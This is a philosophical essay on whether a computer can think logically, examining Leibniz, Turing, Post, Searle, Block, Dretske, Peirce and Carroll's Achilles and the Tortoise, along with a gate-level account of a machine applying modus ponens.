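# Consciousness, rule-following and whether a computer can think logically

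## The question, the argument and its terms

Whether a computer can think logically is a question for both logic and the philosophy of mind. A computer carries out instructions one after another. Many people feel that this cannot be what a person does when she sees that a conclusion follows from things she already knows. Others answer that the parts of a brain also do only what physical law makes them do, yet brains reason. The dispute predates the electronic computer by more than two centuries, and the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) agreed partly with each side.

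Leibniz hoped to turn reasoning into calculation. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, reconstructs the plan from his letters and unpublished papers. Leibniz wanted a notation, the "universal characteristic", with a sign for each simple idea and a combination of signs for each complex one, so that a formula would have the same structure as the thought it expressed. Rules for rewriting formulas would then take the place of the laws of logic, just as the rules of algebra already let people rearrange an equation without thinking about the quantities in it. Two philosophers who disagreed would take up their pens and say "Let us calculate!", and any fallacy would show up as an error in calculation.

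Leibniz did not regard this as a poor substitute for thought. In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684; English translation 2004), he considered someone thinking about a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. She usually uses the words without thinking about the nature of a side, of equality or of a thousand, and trusts that she could explain them if she had to. Leibniz called this "blind or symbolic thinking" and found it in algebra, arithmetic and nearly everywhere else. He also held that any correct calculation is an argument in proper logical form.

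Yet Leibniz denied that a machine could perceive anything. In the *Monadology* (begun in 1714; English translation 1997), he imagines a machine whose construction supposedly makes it think and feel. It is enlarged until a visitor can walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts. By "perception" he meant more than conscious experience, since he thought people have many perceptions they are unaware of. So if the argument works, it rules out both conscious and unconscious perception in a machine.

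Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, remarks that it is unclear how Leibniz's mill argument goes, and that readers have taken it to start from quite different assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* takes it to assume that a perception is a single whole, and that nothing with parts can have one. A mirror, by contrast, represents a body piecemeal, with the top of the glass showing the top of the body. On this reading, someone who doubts that only a thing without parts can perceive has little reason to accept the conclusion. The argument also applies to brains as much as to machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, a visitor walking between the neurons of a giant brain would see squirts of chemicals at best. Leibniz could accept this because he thought the mind immaterial. Anyone who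 believes that brains think, and wants to use the argument against computers, has to say what a brain has that the mill lacks.

### The argument and the view against it

Leibniz's two convictions do not contradict each other, since a calculus may deliver correct conclusions while nothing in the machinery perceives them. But many people have felt a conflict between mechanism and thought, and it is possible to set their reasoning out in steps. Call it the non-mechanical argument:

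1. Whatever a computer does by running a program is mechanical.
2. No conscious thought is mechanical.
3. All logical thinking is conscious thought.
4. Therefore nothing a computer does by running a program is logical thinking.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are all true, the conclusion must be true. Suppose that a computer did think logically by running a program. By premise 3, running the program would be conscious thought, so by premise 2 it would not be mechanical. But by premise 1 it would be mechanical, which is a contradiction. Anyone who accepts the three premises must therefore accept the conclusion, provided that "mechanical" means the same in premises 1 and 2 and "conscious thought" means the same in premises 2 and 3.

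The conclusion concerns only what a computer does by running a program. A machine might still think because of something else about it, such as its chemistry.

The opposing position, the hosting view, is that a physical system whose parts obey exact rules can carry a process that is itself logical thinking. These parts, such as the transistors in a computer or the neurons in a brain, make up the substrate. A pocket calculator can add even though none of its transistors can. Everyone accepts that an arrangement can have an ability that none of its parts has, but people disagree about whether logical thinking is such an ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, functionalists have a general reason to think it is, because they define mental states by their causal roles and hold that the material filling the role makes no difference. Their critics ask whether a computer built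 from buckets of water could plausibly feel pain.

A supporter of the hosting view has to reject at least one premise. She can deny premise 2 by saying that conscious thought is mechanical at the level of the neurons, or deny premise 3 by saying that some logical thinking is not conscious. She need not claim that any existing computer thinks logically, only that the exact rules its parts follow do not prevent a computer from doing so.

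### Four meanings of "thinks logically"

Much depends on what it takes to think logically, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

The least demanding sense of "thinking logically" is valid output, meaning that the conclusions follow from the premises. A pupil who copies every answer on a logic worksheet from a good student has valid output, but nobody would praise her reasoning.

Form-driven thinking also requires the thinker to take the steps because of the logical form of the premises, not through luck or memorised answers. A child who is told that all wugs are daxes and that Pim is a wug will say that Pim is a dax. She doesn't know what a wug is and cannot have memorised the answer, so she can rely only on the pattern of the sentences.

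Understanding requires that the premises and the conclusion mean something to the system itself. For example, a cook reads that a sauce contains peanuts, hears that a guest is allergic to them, and doesn't serve the guest that sauce. She knows what peanuts are and what would happen if the guest ate some.

A thinker with conscious grasp is aware that the conclusion follows. Suppose a traveller sees that the station clock shows 11.50 and that the timetable gives the last train as 11.40. She believes that she has missed it, and she is also aware that this follows from the clock and the timetable. The cook may not have had this awareness, if she acted from long practice before noticing that anything followed.

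These meanings do not form a simple order in which each includes the one before. A person may understand every word of an argument and still draw a conclusion that does not follow, so understanding does not guarantee valid output. People also feel certain of fallacies, so a feeling of certainty is not the same as conscious grasp.

The status of premise 3 depends on what "logical thinking" means. If it means conscious grasp, the premise is true almost by definition, and the argument's conclusion is only that running a program does not make a computer aware that anything follows. If valid output is enough, the premise is false, since a calculator gets its sums right and we need not suppose it is conscious. If logical thinking means taking form-driven steps, or understanding, the premise is a substantial claim that needs support. Some philosophers distinguish understanding from consciousness,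 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on such a view a program might create understanding without creating consciousness.

All four meanings concern inference, the act of drawing a conclusion from premises. This act differs from the logical relation between premises and conclusion, which holds whether or not anyone thinks of it. A philosopher writing in Glass Bead observes that standard modern logic is about the relation and covers little about the act. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine similarly notes that a proof shows that a statement is true but doesn't record the thinking that led someone to believe it. We can therefore use a logic textbook to determine whether an argument is valid, but not whether someone or something has reasoned.

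### Rules, symbols and meanings

People often say that a computer "only follows instructions". To conform to a rule is to behave as the rule requires, whether or not the rule helps produce the behaviour. A driver stuck behind a tractor conforms to a speed limit she has never heard of. To follow a rule is to let it guide one's behaviour, and on many accounts this requires understanding the rule. A driver who reads the speed limit sign and slows down is following the limit.

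A computer is hard to classify. Changing one line of its program can change what it does, whereas the speed limit has no effect on the driver behind the tractor, but it is much less clear that the machine understands the line. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a computer with a person who follows written instructions, it puts the computer's "follows" in quotation marks and adds "in some sense". The popular phrase about computers following instructions therefore helps the non-mechanical argument less than it seems to. If following requires understanding, a computer that really follows instructions already understands something. Otherwise, the phrase means only that the stored program causes what the machine does.

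These instructions work on symbols. A formal system consists of a set of symbols, some starting formulas, and rules for deriving new formulas by shape alone. A small one might have the letters A, B and C and an arrow as its symbols, and three starting formulas: A, A → B, and B → C. Its only rule is that anyone who has written a formula, and also that formula followed by an arrow and a second formula, may write the second formula by itself. From A and A → B the rule gives B, and from B and B → C it gives C. A person could apply this rule correctly without knowing what the arrow means.

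The shapes and arrangement of the symbols are the system's syntax, and what the symbols mean is its semantics. If A means that it has rained, B that the street is wet, C that the street is slippery, and the arrow means "if … then", the same marks express sensible reasoning about a street. The German logician Gottlob Frege devised a notation of this kind in 1879. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, he used it to break proofs into steps so simple that they would be unmistakably valid and could be checked mechanically.

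A belief that the street is slippery is about the street, and philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. It is easy to see how the letter C can be about a street for the person who chose that interpretation, but much harder to see whether it can be about a street for the machine that writes it. The American philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment about a man handling Chinese characters by rule to argue that syntax alone never gives a system intentionality.

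### Long division by rote

"Consciousness" also has two meanings. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. A person has conscious access to information when she can report it and use it in reasoning. The two usually occur together in waking life, but philosophers disagree about whether either can occur without the other.

A woman divides 7,406 by 23 on paper, using the method she learned at school, though she could not explain why it works. She finds that 23 goes into 74 three times, writes 3, subtracts 69, gets 5 and brings down the 0. It goes into 50 twice, so she writes 2, subtracts 46, gets 4 and brings down the 6. It goes into 46 exactly twice, so her answer is 322. She has nothing to decide along the way. The philosopher in Glass Bead would call her work algorithmic, because the rules both permit each step and determine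 which rule applies next. In chess, by contrast, the rules permit many moves, and the player has to find a good one.

The woman is conscious in both senses. There is something it is like for her to do the sum, even if it is only tedious, and if asked what she is subtracting, she will answer "46".

If "mechanical" means "by fixed steps", her division is both mechanical and conscious, so premise 2 is false. The argument still fails if premise 2 is weakened to "some conscious thought is not mechanical", because logical thinking might be conscious thought that is mechanical.

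"Mechanical" may instead mean "without consciousness". Premise 2 is then true by definition, but premise 1 becomes the claim that a computer running a program is never conscious. That is a large part of what the argument had to show, and a supporter of the hosting view has no reason to grant it in advance. If "mechanical" refers to fixed steps in premise 1 and to the absence of consciousness in premise 2, each premise is easy to accept, but the conclusion does not follow because the premises use the word in different senses.

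People understandably confuse the two meanings of "mechanical." Couturat calls Leibniz's rules for signs mechanical because they govern physical changes to marks and because, with practice, the hand of the person calculating follows them out of habit. Physical changes imply neither consciousness nor its absence, but habit suggests inattention, and in everyday speech answering "mechanically" means answering without thinking.

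A better reply for a defender of the argument is that the woman is conscious of her digits but does not grasp why 322 is the answer, and that this grasp is what mattered. Premise 2 would then be that consciously grasping that a conclusion follows never consists in taking fixed steps, and premise 3 would be that all logical thinking is conscious grasping of this kind. This version is still valid, and the rote division does not refute it.

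The division does not support the revised premise 2 either. Someone who knew exactly why the method works could write the same column of figures, and according to Glass Bead, the notation does not force one reading on its user. The premise therefore needs its own argument. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has offered one, which The Philosophers' Magazine quotes and disputes. He holds that people must consciously "see" that a mathematical argument is valid, and that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows this seeing to be non-algorithmic.

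### Turing's computer was a person

The woman with her pencil is close to the original model of a mechanical procedure. In 1936 a "computer" was ordinarily a person who computes, and the English mathematician Alan Turing reached his definition by analysing what such a person does. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints extracts in which he starts with someone writing symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and then removes whatever the calculation doesn't need. A single strip of squares works as well as a page. The stock of symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many some would differ too little to tell apart. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once; for example, nobody can tell a row of sixteen nines from a row of fifteen at a glance. Turing also assumed a finite number of "states of mind",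 because among infinitely many some would be so alike that the person would confuse them.

Turing then divided the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. Each operation either changes at most one symbol or moves the person's view by a limited distance, and it may also change her state of mind. Her state of mind and the symbols in view determine what she does next. Turing could therefore describe a machine to do her work, with one internal configuration for each of her states of mind.

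Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, also shows how to avoid mentioning states of mind. The person may stop, forget the work and come back later, provided that she leaves a note with instructions for continuing. If she does one step at each sitting and then writes the next note, the current note and the symbols on the strip determine the rest of the calculation at every stage. Both are physical marks that anyone could inspect.

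Turing took his idea of a mechanical procedure from a conscious person at work, which counts against treating "mechanical" as another word for "unconscious". It does not show that the machine is conscious. Turing kept only the role that the person's states of mind play in selecting the next step. A supporter of the hosting view may think that the reasoning needed only this role. Her opponent will say that Turing left out the meaning of the symbols and the person's awareness of it.

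The American logician Emil Post independently reached a very similar analysis in the same year as Turing. Epstein and Carnielli reprint his paper as well. Post's worker follows a fixed list of numbered directions as he moves along an endless row of boxes. He can do five things: mark a box, erase a mark, step right, step left, and tell whether his box is marked. Post wanted his description to be faithful to psychology as well as logically powerful, but he put aside the question of how a row of marks comes to stand for a meaningful problem. He assumed that an "outside agency" would put the problem into symbols before the worker began.

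## A computer deriving a conclusion from premises

Post left it to an outside agency to put a problem into symbols. Suppose someone has done this and typed two formulas into a computer, P → Q and P, where P means "it has rained" and Q means "the street is wet". The computer displays Q. The rule behind this inference, modus ponens, was the only rule of the small formal system described earlier. We can trace the inference down through the machine until we see only electrical parts.

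### From the program to the gate

The program keeps its formulas in a list. It goes through the list until it reaches a formula with an arrow, and splits that formula at the arrow. It compares the first part with each formula on the list, one character at a time, and if it finds a match, it adds a copy of the second part to the list. Here the first part is P and the list contains P, so the program adds Q. Modus ponens is a procedure the program carries out, not a formula on the list, and this difference matters to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise.

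The machine stores each letter as a string of binary digits, or bits. In ASCII, a common code, P is 1010000 and Q is 1010001. To check whether two characters match, the machine compares their bits in pairs. In a simple design, each pair goes to a small circuit that outputs 1 if the bits are the same and 0 if they differ. Comparing P with P gives seven 1s. Comparing P with Q gives six 1s and a 0, because the codes differ in the last place. The machine can then combine the seven results with AND gates. An AND gate has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Six such gates in a chain reduce the seven results to one bit. If that bit is 1, the machine copies the part of the formula after the arrow.

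The gates do not contain 1s and 0s either. The American philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a gate whose inputs and output are always at either 4 volts or 7 volts. The output is 4 volts if both inputs are, and 7 volts otherwise. What the gate computes depends on which voltage we count as 1:

| First input | Second input | Output | If 4 volts is 1 | If 4 volts is 0 |
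|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 4 volts | 7 volts | 7 volts | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 7 volts | 4 volts | 7 volts | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 7 volts | 7 volts | 7 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If 4 volts counts as 1, this is an AND gate. If 4 volts counts as 0, it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. A gate doesn't have to be electrical. Block draws an AND gate made of mice, cheese and a cat on a leash. The cat strains hard enough to open a third mouse's way to the cheese only when two mice come into view. Block calls the gates "primitive processors" because cognitive scientists can say what they do but leave the explanation of how they do it to another discipline, such as electronics.

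No single gate draws the conclusion about the street. Whether the computer's conclusions follow from its premises depends on the program's rule. The gates would work just as exactly if that rule were fallacious, for example if it added P to the list whenever the list contained P → Q and Q. The computer would then conclude that it had rained even when the street was wet because someone had hosed it down.

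### How a rule about shapes can preserve truth

The connection between a rule about shapes and truth is easier to see in a simpler case that Block explains, a circuit that adds two bits. Both bits go to an AND gate and to a second gate whose output is 1 if its inputs differ. The second gate supplies the right-hand digit of the answer, and the AND gate supplies the digit to carry. If both bits are 1, the circuit gives 10, which is two in binary. We can describe everything the circuit does to these numerals without mentioning numbers. But each numeral stands for a number, and for every pair of inputs the circuit's output stands for the correct sum. In Block's view, this match explains how a device that manipulates symbols can add numbers.

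For a logic, the corresponding match is soundness. A set of rules is sound if it never leads from true formulas to a false one, and logicians can prove that a set of rules has this property. The proof for modus ponens starts from the meaning that standard logic gives the arrow:

| P | Q | P → Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

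P → Q and P are both true only in the first row, and Q is also true there, so applying the rule once to true formulas always gives a true formula. Suppose the program starts from a list of true formulas. The first formula it adds is derived from two true ones, so it is true. The list still contains only truths, so the second addition is true for the same reason, and so is every later one, however long the program runs. The fallacious rule can lead from truths to a falsehood, because in the third row P → Q and Q are true but P is false.

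The proof depends on what the arrow means but not on what P and Q mean, so it covers streets, prime numbers and subjects the programmer has never heard of. People give this proof about the program, which can run without containing it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle sets out the case he wants to attack, which includes the idea that, "within certain well known limits", relations between the forms of sentences can mirror relations between their meanings. On this view, a computer that gets the forms right need not use the meanings. Soundness guarantees valid output whether or not the machine understands anything, so it does not answer Searle's objection that syntax is never sufficient for semantics.

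### Permitted steps and chosen steps

The rules of a sound logic permit only valid steps, but they don't determine which step to take. In many systems of logic, we may derive "P or Q" from P, whatever Q is, then "(P or Q) or R", and so on for ever. All these conclusions follow, but hardly any are useful. Someone looking for a proof, like a chess player, has to choose. If ten steps are open to her at each point, a particular proof of six steps is one of a million possible sequences. A program that proves theorems therefore needs a search strategy as well as rules.

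The Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, was an early program with such a strategy. *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), a report for the American research organisation RAND, specifies the program and contrasts it with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used. The Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but may fail. Its designers chose heuristics similar to those they had observed in people solving problems. One was to work backwards from the conclusion. Given A, A → B and B → C, and asked to prove C, a program of this kind looks for a formula that ends in C, finds B → C, and makes B its new goal. It then finds A → B, and the proof is complete because A is a premise.

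The three men then programmed a computer to this specification and reported on its performance in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). They took their problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. It found no proof of the other fourteen, which is different from producing a false proof. A poor strategy can make a sound program search in vain, but it cannot make the program prove a falsehood from true premises.

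The heuristics were instructions too, so the program chose its steps as mechanically as it took them. Its designers had chosen the general methods in advance, but the program still had to search because they had not worked out which formula it should try next in each proof.

### Jevons's machine and what it left to the user

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Logical Machines* (1887), asked how much of the work of thinking a machine could do and how much required a living mind. He examined two machines, one by the English logician William Stanley Jevons and one by the American Allan Marquand.

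Jevons's machine had a keyboard for entering premises with up to four terms. Suppose the user enters "All D is C" and "All C is B". The terms A, B, C and D allow sixteen kinds of thing, such as a thing that is A, B and C but not D. The premises rule out eight of these, and the machine displays the other eight. Every remaining kind that includes D also includes B, so it follows that all D is B. But the machine does not display that sentence, and the user has to work it out by studying the columns of letters. Peirce thought this much harder than drawing the conclusion without the machine. He considered Marquand's design far better, though its user also had to pick out the conclusion from a list of possibilities.

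Peirce nevertheless thought that these machines reasoned, and he called their secret "very simple". The builder has to set up the same relation between parts of the machine that the reasoning depends on. To represent "if A then B", she connects two parts so that whenever event A occurs in the machine, event B must occur too. If she connects B to C in the same way, A will also bring about C, although she never connected them directly. Peirce held that a person reasoning without a machine does substantially the same thing when she forms an image that fits the premises and observes the result. He even accepted that every machine, including a chemist's distilling apparatus, is a reasoning machine to this extent, because the relations between its parts involve other relations that nobody expressly intended.

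Peirce also thought that every machine had two weaknesses. First, it has no initiative, so it cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. He mentioned a theorem in geometry whose proof uses only a few premises and very simple inferences but takes 70 or 80 steps, and he asked how anyone could make a machine that would find its way through such a labyrinth. Second, a machine's capacity is fixed, whereas a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can always add more letters.

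The Logic Theorist shows that a machine can choose between procedures, at least for short proofs, and later programs have found much longer ones. Turing's endless tape removes the fixed limit on the number of letters in theory, and adding memory raises it in practice. Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied the theorems, so in that sense Peirce was right that the machine does not find its own problems. But students also work on problems set by others, and nobody concludes from this that they are not reasoning.

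Peirce took a stricter view elsewhere. According to a catalogue description of his undated manuscript *Reasoning and Instinct*, he denied that logical machines are strictly reasoning machines, because they cannot criticise themselves or correct defects that arise. A program can check each line of its own proof and delete any that break the rules, so the objection holds only if self-criticism means more than such checking. If Peirce meant that a reasoner must be aware of why a step is good or bad, he was requiring conscious understanding, which neither Jevons nor Newell and his colleagues claimed to have built.

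### A prover and a table of stored proofs

Someone who sees only the finished proofs cannot tell how a program arrived at them. Suppose a team of logicians solves every problem up to a certain length and stores the proofs in a table. A very simple program could then look up a problem and display its proof.

Block used an imaginary machine of this kind to criticise the idea that intelligence is just the ability to pass Turing's test. A judge in the test exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though far too large for any real machine to store. Block imagines programmers who write one sensible reply to every possible opening message, perhaps the reply his Aunt Bubbles would give. They then do the same for everything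 the judge could say next, and so on until the replies cover a full hour of conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would do as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles, but Block says it has the intelligence of a jukebox, because the programmers thought of every clever remark. Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead". Block's argument does not depend on whether anyone could build it, because the definition of intelligence he is attacking has to fit imaginary cases as well as real ones.

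The table of proofs has valid output for the same reason that Blockhead makes sensible conversation. Its steps are not form-driven, though this is less obvious, because the program matches the shape of the problem against the shapes in the table only to find the stored answer. If a logician had mistakenly stored R as the answer to "P → Q and P", the program would display R for that problem and still answer the others correctly. The prover's conclusion depends instead on how the premises are built, because one rule handles all these cases. If Q is replaced with S in the premise, S appears in the conclusion, even if nobody has considered that problem before. An error in the rule would affect every problem that used it.

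This does not mean that a machine must work as people do. Block answers the charge of chauvinism about human methods by saying that he objects only that Blockhead's own method is unintelligent. People look things up in memory too. Someone who multiplies 38 by 7 probably remembers that 7 times 8 is 56 and works out the rest, so part of her answer comes from a memorized table and part from a procedure. It is therefore better to ask which of a thinker's steps are form-driven than whether the whole thinker is.

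### Whether a calculator really adds

The prover passes two of the four tests for thinking logically, valid output and form-driven steps. The American philosopher Fred Dretske objected in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that machines do not even add, because the meanings of their symbols have no effect on what the machines do. A calculator's circuits respond to voltages, so if we decided that its numerals stood for musical notes, the same currents would flow and the same shapes would light up. A child who puts two apples with three and writes "5", by contrast, does so partly because of what the numerals mean to her. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske similarly denies that computers truly deal with numerical information, because the symbols would need to have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them.

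An easy reply is that the objection would show that people cannot add either, since neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings. Dretske therefore needs a difference between people and calculators that gives meaning a role in the human case. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), Larry Hauser reports that, for Dretske, the difference is that computers lack causal connections between signs and the things they signify. The sight and sound of dogs can prompt a person to think "dog", but no such connection links dogs to the word stored in a computer.

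Hauser doubts that meaning needs such direct connections. People blind from birth can talk sensibly about red, and it would be absurd to say that most of the words in Helen Keller's books meant little to her because she could neither see nor hear. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, since nobody can see the number two or be affected by it. Perhaps meaning two by "2" requires only the ability to apply the numeral to pairs of things, as we do in counting. A calculator can do this kind of counting, since it can count key presses and its own repetitions of a step. Hauser concludes that it has enough contact with the world to mean two by the binary numeral 10.

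That conclusion seems too quick. When a calculator counts key presses, three presses cause the state that stands for three, and no observer has to assign that connection. But when someone types in a sum, the circuits may produce the answer without using the ability to count. A defender of Dretske can reasonably ask why an ability that played no part in the sum should give the sum's numerals their meaning. Hauser's reply works better against the claim that no symbol in any computer could mean anything to that computer.

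Hauser's larger argument is that calculating is thinking and his calculator calculates, so his calculator thinks. William Rapaport answers that this is true in a weak and unexciting sense of "thinking", but false in a stronger sense that requires more than calculating. The same distinction applies to the prover. It thinks logically if valid output and form-driven steps are enough, but if understanding is also necessary, a sound rule and a good search strategy don't show that it thinks logically, because P may still mean nothing to it.

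### Searle's wall

Searle's objection goes deeper, because it challenges the claim that the prover's steps are driven by form. He points out that we define a carburettor by its physical effect, but a computer by whether we can treat its states as 0s and 1s. No physicist could find the 0s and 1s by examining the machine. Someone has to assign them, as with the gate that can be either AND or OR. Searle adds that this assignment is too easy. The wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program, so the wall is running WordStar by the textbook definition of computation. If he is right, a computer derives Q from P only because its users interpret it that way, and without them it is just an electronic circuit.

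Searle says his earlier argument, about the man with the Chinese characters, took it for granted that the computer has symbols. He now claims that physical states are not symbols until someone uses them as symbols. He also contrasts the machine with Turing's human computer, who writes what she does because she consciously follows rules. He says the machine does not literally follow any rules, although its makers designed it to behave exactly as if it did.

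Block replies that Searle has left out what the wall would have done in other circumstances. Suppose we call two features of the wall "0" and "1", call a feature it has a moment later "1", and say that the wall has computed 0 + 1 = 1. For the wall to be an adder, it must also be true that if the second input had been 0, the output would have been 0, and nothing about the wall makes this true. The prover passes the corresponding test, because if the second premise had been R instead of P, the program would not have added Q, and if the first had been P → S, it would have added S. Such statements about what would have happened, called counterfactuals, are also what distinguished the prover from the table of stored proofs.

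In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers answers Hilary Putnam's related argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers argues that Putnam's proof fails, though he thinks it shows that we need a better account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

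Searle allows that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but he denies that this answers his main point. We might find an object in nature with the shape of a chair, he says, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used it as one. Block agrees that what a thing computes is partly up to us, but denies that it is wholly up to us. The voltages are evidence for his view, because we can choose to read a gate as AND or as OR, but our choice of label cannot make an unresponsive gate respond to its inputs. Form-driven steps require this kind of response, which does not depend on anyone describing it.

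Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, considers systems that implement several automata at the same time, as the gate implements both AND and OR. If having a mind were just a matter of implementing the right automaton, such a system might have more than one mind, which is awkward for people who want computation to explain the mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period any open physical system goes through a series of states matching those of a given program running on a given input, and he concludes that nobody can explain feelings and visual experiences by their functional role.

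Bishop's argument is a problem for anyone who says that running a program produces experience, because it is hard to see why a feeling now should depend on what would have happened with a different input. The argument has much less force against the claim that a program takes steps because of the form of its input. Saying that the prover wrote Q because of the form of its premises implies that other premises would have made a difference.

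## Achilles and the Tortoise on what it takes to infer

A proving program keeps its premises on a list, but it applies modus ponens without needing to list it as a premise. The Oxford logician Lewis Carroll imagined a reasoner who has only the list in his dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (*Mind*, 1895). Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* reprints the dialogue in full.

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise asks him to write down a small piece of reasoning from Euclid, which runs roughly as follows:

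- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. But the Tortoise says that a reader might accept A and B without yet accepting that Z is true if A and B are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as such a reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the missing statement C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true.

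The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook, but it still does not accept Z, because it might fail to see that Z follows from the three premises it now has. So Achilles asks it to grant D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D and still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that logic will force it to, and the Tortoise tells him to write that down too. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, and several million are still to come.

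Achilles went wrong when he offered C. C is redundant if Z follows from A and B, and false if it doesn't, because C is the claim that Z must be true whenever A and B are. Either way, writing C down cannot turn a bad argument into a good one. Z does follow from A and B, so the Tortoise had every premise it needed from the start and only had to infer Z.

### Knowing how to take the step

Suppose that a thinker could infer a conclusion only after accepting the further statement that her premises support it. That statement would become another premise, the same requirement would apply to the longer list of premises, and no list would ever be long enough. Since people do draw conclusions, inferring cannot consist only in accepting statements. Replacing the statement with an instruction does not help either. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) imagines the Tortoise accepting the rule "From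 A and B infer Z" but still refusing to accept Z.

Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, proposes a way to end the list. Achilles could offer the premise that Z follows from A, B and this very premise. If the Tortoise accepts the new premise, it cannot then deny that Z follows from everything it has accepted without denying that premise. Simchen avoids Carroll's "if … true" wording because a self-citing premise of that kind would let anyone prove that the moon is made of green cheese. The Tortoise can no longer ask for another premise, but Simchen says it can still simply fail or refuse to draw the conclusion.

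The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought the missing element was a skill. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see how they connect. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and recites it alongside the premises, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason," Ryle writes. The teacher has mistaken an ability for a piece of information, because knowing a rule of inference means knowing how to move from accepting some things to accepting others. A pupil may know the logicians' formulas by heart and still argue badly, or argue well without having heard of logic.

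Ryle was attacking the wider doctrine that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for doing it. People can consider rules intelligently or stupidly. If considering a rule intelligently required first considering another rule, no intelligent act could begin. Ryle concluded that a person who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner, and need not do a second thing in her head.

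His conclusion counts against the view that thinking logically means consciously consulting a rule before each step. But Ryle, like Peirce, also expected a good reasoner to detect and correct fallacies, which takes more than applying modus ponens.

### Logic does not say what to believe

Harman argues that principles like modus ponens are not about belief. Suppose a woman believes that her brother is at home, and that if he is at home, his car is in the drive. She looks out and sees an empty drive. Modus ponens is still valid, but she would be foolish to conclude that the car is there. She should give up one of her two beliefs, and modus ponens does not determine which.

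Even when a conclusion is acceptable, there may be no point in drawing it. Any belief has endless trivial consequences, and Harman thinks it would be irrational to fill one's memory with them. A conclusion can also be much less certain than each of the premises it follows from. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten unrelated claims should be only about 35 per cent sure that all ten are true. Harman adds that a sensible person believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, and with that belief included, her beliefs cannot all be true.

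For Harman, reasoning means revising one's beliefs, which may involve dropping some of them, and an argument is only an aid to this. By that standard, a simple prover constructs arguments but does not yet reason, because it never gives up a premise. A programmer could add a procedure for withdrawing premises, so Harman's distinction does not separate computers from people. But it does show that a machine could take only valid steps and still reason poorly.

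### Searle's gap

Searle uses Carroll's dialogue against the idea that rationality is mainly a matter of following rules. His argument appears in the first chapter of *Rationality in Action* (2001) and in an essay with much of the same material in *Rationality and Irrationality* (2001), edited by Brogaard and Smith. His example infers that the ground will be wet from the premises that it will rain tonight and that if it rains, the ground will be wet. Searle thinks that anyone who cites modus ponens to justify this inference has already made Achilles' mistake, because they have made the argument depend on something outside its premises. In his view, the meaning of the premises is enough to guarantee the conclusion, and modus ponens only describes a pattern shared by countless arguments that are valid without it. He adds that anyone who thinks we need a rule to get from "p" and "if p then q"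 to "q" should also think we need one to get from "p" to "p".

Searle grants that a computer programmed with a rule about the shapes of symbols can exactly mirror reasoning about rain. But he complains that the success of such models has made people forget that meaning is what makes human reasoning valid.

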